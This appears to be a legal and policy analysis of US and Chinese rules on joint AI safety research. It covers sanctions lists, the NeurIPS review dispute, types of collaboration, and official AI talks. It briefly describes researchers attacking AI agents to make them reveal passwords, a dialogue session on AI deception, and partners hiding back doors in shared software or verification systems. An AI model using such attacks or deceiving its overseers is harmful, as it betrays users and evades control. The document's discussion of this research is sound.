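The **1260H list** has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies since June 2026, and a ban on buying their products through others follows in June 2027. The list does not ban private grants, investments or joint papers. It affects researchers mainly indirectly, because universities and banks often treat a listed company as a risk. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the proposed investment rules would prohibit deals with listed companies that would otherwise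 only require notification. This would matter more for chip companies than for AI developers, because the proposal would ban investment in AI developers whether or not they are listed.

The Pentagon's list has also been changing quickly. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it the same day. The drug company WuXi AppTec was on the list by mid-June and off it by mid-November. Anyone dealing with a large Chinese technology company needs to check the latest version.

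Huawei is on the Entity List and two of these three lists. An American researcher therefore needs a licence to send it private evaluation code and may not trade its securities if any are on the market. The Pentagon may not hire the company. Unlike an SDN listing, these listings do not freeze Huawei's property or make ordinary payments to it unlawful.

### Publishing and the NeurIPS dispute

Even the SDN list has an exception for publishing. The emergency powers statute behind most US sanctions does not let the president ban, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It covers books, papers, films and recordings in any format, so an American may read, buy or reprint a finished paper from a blocked institution.

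The Treasury does not apply the exception for informational material to a commissioned report until someone has written it, and it can treat substantial rewriting as a service to the author. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many computing journals, that editing papers from Iran needed a licence. In April 2004 it accepted peer review and ordinary editing. That December, after publishers sued, it issued general permission for most publishing work with several sanctioned countries.

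The question came up again in March 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in the dispute that Xinhua reported without naming the conference. According to other press reports at the time, the conference handbook stated that the American foundation that runs NeurIPS could not provide services, including peer review, to sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US government tool that searches several lists at once. Read literally, the rule excluded researchers at organisations such as Huawei, even though no US sanction prevented the conference from reviewing their papers.

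The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, called on its members not to submit or review papers. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars' travel to NeurIPS and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing researchers. Some Chinese academics gave up their roles as reviewers or organisers.

NeurIPS apologised within days, saying that a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to link to much broader restrictions than it had to follow. It limited the exclusion to institutions on the SDN list. It is less clear whether all the Chinese bodies then withdrew their measures.

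The corrected rule allows submissions from the main Chinese universities and AI laboratories, including those on the Entity List. The law is less settled for institutions on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The exception protects the paper and probably ordinary peer review, but registering an SDN institution's staff or letting them present could still be a service that needs a licence. A conference with few lawyers may find it easier to turn these authors away.

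## Which kinds of collaboration both legal systems permit

Chinese and US law both permit most open safety research. Of eight common kinds of collaboration, four need no permit for the work itself and three need a filing in China. Whether the eighth, a secondment, is permitted depends on facts the researcher may be unable to find out. The table covers collaborations with an American participant and no military or intelligence customers. The Chinese partners are not on the Entity List unless a row names one that is.

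| Collaboration | Deciding rule in China | Deciding rule in the US | Result | Change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open paper with a Tsinghua group | Overseas NGO Law, Article 53: exempts academic exchange | EAR exclusion for research that the authors intend to publish | Open | A sponsor gains the right to block publication: the results become subject to the EAR |
| Talk at BAAI's conference | Overseas NGO Law: does not require a filing from a visiting professor | EAR exclusion for published material | Open | The speaker explains an unpublished method in a private session: US licence |
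| Separate testing of a published Zhipu model | None, if the testing happens abroad | EAR exclusion for published weights | Open | The testers send Zhipu private code: US licence |
| Private testing abroad of an unreleased Chinese model | Registration duty for technologies on the draft export list | EAR: cover any unpublished test code sent back | Open with filing | The draft becomes final: Chinese licence |
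| One-year grant to a registered Beijing non-profit | Overseas NGO Law: temporary activity | Tax law: supervision of the grant | Open with filing | The recipient is a company: closed unless an eligible partner joins |
| US researcher on secondment to a Chinese laboratory | Counter-Espionage Law and technology export rules | Section 744.6 and the EAR | Unclear | The laboratory serves military intelligence: closed without a licence |
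| Foundation's cloud credits for a Chinese team | Overseas NGO Law: credits probably count as funding | Remote access rule: does not cover chips in the US | Open with filing | The foundation equips a server room in Singapore for the team: probably a US licence |
| Closed expert dialogue in Singapore | Exit rules for some Chinese guests | EAR: cover unpublished technology | Open, if the guests may travel | Someone shares a private method with BAAI staff: US licence |

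### Papers, talks and published models

The US exclusion for research intended for publication does not depend on who the co-author is, so it would cover the same paper if the other authors worked at BAAI. The difficulties come from material the authors don't publish. Suppose a Californian and a Tsinghua professor each find ways to make AI agents reveal passwords, and they agree to publish only the success rates. If the Californian's attack prompts are EAR99, she can email them to Tsinghua. Her co-author might not be allowed to email his to her, because China's vulnerability rules restrict giving undisclosed flaws to people abroad. They should settle whether he can share his prompts before they divide the work.

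A professor can speak at BAAI's conference and answer questions from published work, as Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton could in June 2025. Unlike an employee who attends as a guest, an American think tank that wants to sponsor a session would normally need a Chinese partner and a filing, because sponsoring is an activity in mainland China.

Testing Zhipu's published models requires no contact with Zhipu. The testers can publish their findings, which Zhipu may read like anyone else.

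### An unreleased model

A foreign tester can get at an unreleased model in three ways, and a different rule is the obstacle to each.

China's registration duty is the obstacle if the company sends abroad the weights of a model on the draft list. Testing the model through an API mostly avoids China's technology controls and is the easiest route under both legal systems, but the developer can record the testers' secret questions.

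If foreign testers visit the company and leave the weights there, they avoid exporting the model, but the Overseas NGO Law may apply to them. A company cannot be the partner for a temporary activity under that law, so a non-profit would have to bring in a university or another eligible body. A foreign testing company would not need such a partner, because the law does not cover businesses. A government institute would not need one either, but a Chinese laboratory may worry more about foreign officials examining its systems than about paperwork.

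### Grants and cloud credits

Both China and the US require a written agreement when a foundation makes a grant to a registered Beijing non-profit. One document can cover most of what is needed for the police filing in China and for the foundation's supervision of the money under US tax law.

The two sets of duties could still conflict. If the police confiscated the money because of a mistake in the filing, the recipient could not return it to the foundation. The agreement should cover this case. It should also require a completed filing before each payment, so the foundation does not send a year's money before the Chinese partner is allowed to receive it.

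Cloud credits are harder to fit into the Chinese filing procedure. When a foundation buys credits for a team in Beijing, it pays an American cloud company and the money never enters China, although the team receives something of value. The Overseas NGO Law was written with bank transfers in mind and doesn't explain how to record credits. Because the law bans unregistered funding in broad terms, it is safer to list them in the filing as in-kind support. A cloud company that donates the credits itself doesn't need to file, because it is not an overseas NGO.

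A Chinese university team that is not on the Entity List does not need a US licence to use eight H100s in Virginia. It must still check Chinese data law before uploading anything, because copying users' conversations to Virginia counts as exporting them. The rules are less clear for BAAI, which is on the Entity List, because the list restricts the supply of items and BIS has changed its view of when computing power counts as an item.

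The limits on computing power abroad could also change. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the remote access rule that BIS issued on 16 November. Chinese buyers can still get some chips under US licences, the most advanced of which is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. The option to buy chips is little help to a small safety group, which would rather rent eight chips for three months than import a server.

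### A secondment

A researcher on secondment is subject to more rules than a visitor because she brings knowledge in, works on the laboratory's own projects and takes knowledge home. She can leave her university's private code in California and ask the laboratory to agree in writing that both sides will publish the joint work.

US law expects an American collaborator to find out whom a Chinese laboratory serves, but this is difficult and is one of the more dangerous things she could do in China. Section 744.6 of the US export regulations bars her from supporting a Chinese military-intelligence user, and she can't protect herself by avoiding the facts, so she ought to ask whether the laboratory has such customers. But an engineer who tells a foreigner about undisclosed military contracts may be breaking Chinese secrecy or espionage law, and the person who asked may also be at risk.

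She can reduce this problem by checking public tenders, company reports and the US lists before she leaves. She can then ask the laboratory for a written description of her own project and its intended users, without asking about the laboratory's other work. This will not satisfy every lawyer, but it gives her a record of what she knew. If the laboratory refuses to describe the project, that would be a good reason not to go.

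Chinese technology rules matter when a seconded researcher goes home. If the Chinese laboratory has taught her an unpublished training method on the draft list, letting her use it in California may be an export that the laboratory has to register. Both sides should agree before the secondment on what she may take back. A secondment to a university group that publishes everything carries nearly the same legal risk as an openly published paper.

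### A closed dialogue

Unofficial talks between experts from rival countries are often called Track II diplomacy. Holding them in Singapore keeps the organisers outside China's Overseas NGO Law, but does not exempt the conversation from the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Presenting material to invited guests who have agreed not to quote each other does not make it public. An American who describes an unpublished EAR99 method normally needs a licence only if she knows it is going to a listed organisation.

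There is plenty to discuss without such methods. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap in how they described every major risk it tracked except privacy. One of the strongest areas of agreement was that users should be told enough about an AI system and its outputs. The paper uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, so it is a better guide to possible agenda items than to current US policy.

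### What has crossed the border in practice

The best-known collaborations have mostly exchanged arguments, drafts and published evidence.

The **International Dialogues on AI Safety** bring together leading scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, had convened five sessions by 2026, at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus' annual essay contest. The Beijing session produced the "red lines" statement, and the Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Participants crossed the border to share their opinions and knowledge of the literature, and they published what they agreed on.

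The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research. Britain's science ministry led the interim edition of May 2024, and 30 countries took part, including China and the United States, along with the European Union and the United Nations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The contributors exchanged drafts and comments on published studies, which is among the lowest-risk kinds of international work under the EAR.

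The **Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities** came out of a conference that the Singapore government hosted in April 2025. Its 88 signatories, from 11 countries, agreed on which research problems matter most. It doesn't commit them to working together, so they shared only a list of research questions across borders.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It describes how developers can identify severe risks, set thresholds and respond when a model approaches them. "Yellow lines" give early warning, and "red lines" mark risks that a developer should not accept. Both organisations work in China, so they did not have to send anything abroad before publication. The framework drew on safety frameworks that Western developers had already published, and foreigners can now read it in English.

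A longer-running example is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre, which began in October 2019. Its twelve rounds have produced, among other things, a glossary of Chinese and American definitions for AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026. China Focus attributes the dialogue's survival partly to private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which continued when relations between the two governments worsened. The legal form probably also helped, because an agreed definition needs no export licence.

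None of these projects is known to have moved unreleased weights, private code or advanced chips between the two countries. But public examples are a biased sample, because a laboratory that privately shared a model with a foreign tester would have little reason to announce it. The essay's claim that research cooperation has "intensified" under the second Trump administration is based on a list of meetings and publications that doesn't include the projects that stopped.

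### Which subjects carry the least risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out which safety research rivals can share. It starts from the observation that they already share a good deal. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show how the listings of Zhipu and BAAI, or the other restrictions of the past two years, have affected collaboration.

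The researchers worry about four things:

- Joint work could push forward dangerous abilities everywhere. Learning from human feedback, for example, makes models more obedient and also more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
- It could reveal secrets outside AI. A realistic study of AI attacks on power networks may require details of how a country protects its own.
- A partner could abuse the access, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

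The researchers then judge four areas of research against these risks. **Verification mechanisms** do well because they check a claim that someone has already made. If a developer declares how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for confirming the figure need not reveal how to train a better model. Partners who build the method together are also more likely to trust the result. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

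Verification has its own dangers. An inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could design the checking system with a hidden way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws.

They also favour **shared protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for reporting one. Partners can write these using what both already know, without giving anyone access to a model. The main risk is political, because governments and companies try to turn standards to their own advantage.

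Shared **infrastructure** is less suitable. Testing software such as the British government's Inspect carries little risk, but developers could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. **Evaluations** are difficult because testers look for the worst a model can do with techniques that draw out its best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve its product. One such technique began as a simple prompt telling the model to "think step by step." Joint tests may also require access to the models themselves.

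This ranking is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. The researchers did not weigh the benefits of each area, and they say nobody should avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. They all work at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might have ranked verification lower, since it could bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### Where the law gives a different answer

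Bucknall and colleagues assess exchanges by the harm they could do. Whether an exchange is legal depends mostly on whether the material is public, what kind of technology it is and who receives it. The two tests give the most similar results for protocols.

| Area | Bucknall and colleagues' judgement | Usually lawful without a licence | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Well suited | Published research on checking training claims | Advanced chips for experiments in China; details of Chinese data centres |
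| Protocols | Well suited | EAR99 test procedures for a public standard, even with BAAI or Zhipu | Procedures that a private group with listed members keeps confidential |
| Infrastructure | More difficult | Open-source testing software | A shared cluster of advanced American chips in China |
| Evaluations | More difficult | Tests of published models; public benchmarks | Attack tools, unreleased weights and undisclosed flaws |

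Joint work on verification faces more legal obstacles once it moves beyond theory. A Chinese and an American group could publish a proof that a checking method works, but to test it on real hardware they might need advanced chips in Beijing, which require a US licence, or an exact account of a Chinese company's computing power, which Chinese officials may regard as sensitive. The groups could instead run the first trials on the American group's own machines, while the Chinese group used a published specification to try to cheat the system.

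Legal permission to share safety work is no evidence that sharing it is wise. Anyone may publish a powerful evaluation technique for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and the EAR then allow anyone to obtain it, including a rival country's military. But an American needs a licence to send BAAI an unpublished filter that only blocks questions about pathogens. A responsible researcher therefore has to consider both whether sharing is legal and whether it is wise.

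US export law also makes it difficult for a private person to share safety technology with a rival country, as governments have sometimes done. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks could be explained without revealing much about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them. An AI safeguard might be worth sharing for the same reasons, but if it is unpublished and the recipient is on the Entity List, its inventor needs a licence first.

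### What the official talks add

The two governments have talked about AI since at least May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The present talks began in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to 聯合新聞網.

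A day later the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The Chinese government's statement was very similar but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

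Bessent described a larger agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account of the speech and adds his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

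Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi reportedly spoke more generally, saying the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, and that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

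The follow-up AI talks were set for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. By early December there seemed to be no public report that they had taken place, so they may have been postponed or held quietly.

The announcements contain no licence, waiver or protected category of research that would exempt private researchers, and an understanding between presidents does not amend the EAR or the Overseas NGO Law. An American who wants to send BAAI private test code needs the same licence after a successful summit as before it. If the governments agree on testing practices, outside researchers will benefit directly only if those practices are published.

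The incident channel is narrower still. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to carry notices about serious accidents, without technical cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger a notice. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

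Official talks could still help indirectly. A Chinese laboratory may find it easier to approve a visit by foreign testers if its government is discussing testing with Washington. Officials could also use the talks to negotiate an exemption, such as an automatic Chinese licence for safety tests or case-by-case US review of protective software, though nobody has reported such an offer. The dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt it.

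### Other countries and their researchers

If a meeting is moved to a third country, a foreign foundation can pay for the room, the interpreters and the Chinese guests' hotels without a filing in China. The limits on the guests' travel and the controls on unpublished technology still apply.

Replacing the American participants avoids more US restrictions than moving the meeting does. A Singaporean researcher who has developed a test without American technology can generally explain it to BAAI without a US licence, and section 744.6 does not bind her if she takes a job in a Chinese laboratory. Singapore's export laws and the Chinese rules still apply.

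Third-country institutes are useful as neutral organisers, but they should not be used to pass American material to a listed organisation. If a researcher in California gives her private code to a Singaporean institute to forward to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the transfer is still an unlicensed export. It would be cleaner for the institute to write its own tests, run them on published Chinese and American models, and send everyone the same report. Both sides would then get the findings without sharing private systems.

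### When institutions avoid lawful work

Institutions often restrict collaboration more than they legally have to. The clearest example in AI is NeurIPS, which briefly excluded authors from a much wider group of Chinese organisations than US sanctions required. Institutions can easily treat several lists with different effects as one general ban, as NeurIPS did.

University rules also discourage collaboration. Northwestern advises caution about commenting on a restricted organisation's paper, and Sidel found layers of approval at Chinese universities. Each rule may be sensible for an office that cannot inspect every email, but together they make lawful work so slow that researchers may abandon it.

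Incentives explain much of the reluctance to approve lawful collaboration. A university may face a heavy penalty if its compliance officer approves a joint project that breaks the law, for instance by violating export controls, but no penalty if she refuses a lawful one. Her refusal harms two professors who never write their paper and people who might have benefited from it. Chinese officials who sponsor foreign non-profits face a similar choice. Vague rules make refusal more attractive because nobody can be sure that a project is lawful.

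There is some evidence of fear among individual scientists. The Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, near the end of a campaign in which the Justice Department prosecuted several researchers over ties to China. About two thirds said they worried about collaborating with China. The survey covered many fields, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer it. It also measured worry about investigations, not confusion about export rules.

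There is no reliable count of lawful AI safety projects that institutions refused. Some projects that never went ahead will have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of money or doubts about whether a partner could speak freely. China Focus notes that Western researchers often wonder whether a Chinese colleague's position is his own or the state's. A university could identify refusals made on legal grounds by having its compliance office name the rule behind each one. For example, BAAI's presence on the Entity List would be a good reason to stop a shipment of chips, but not a joint paper.
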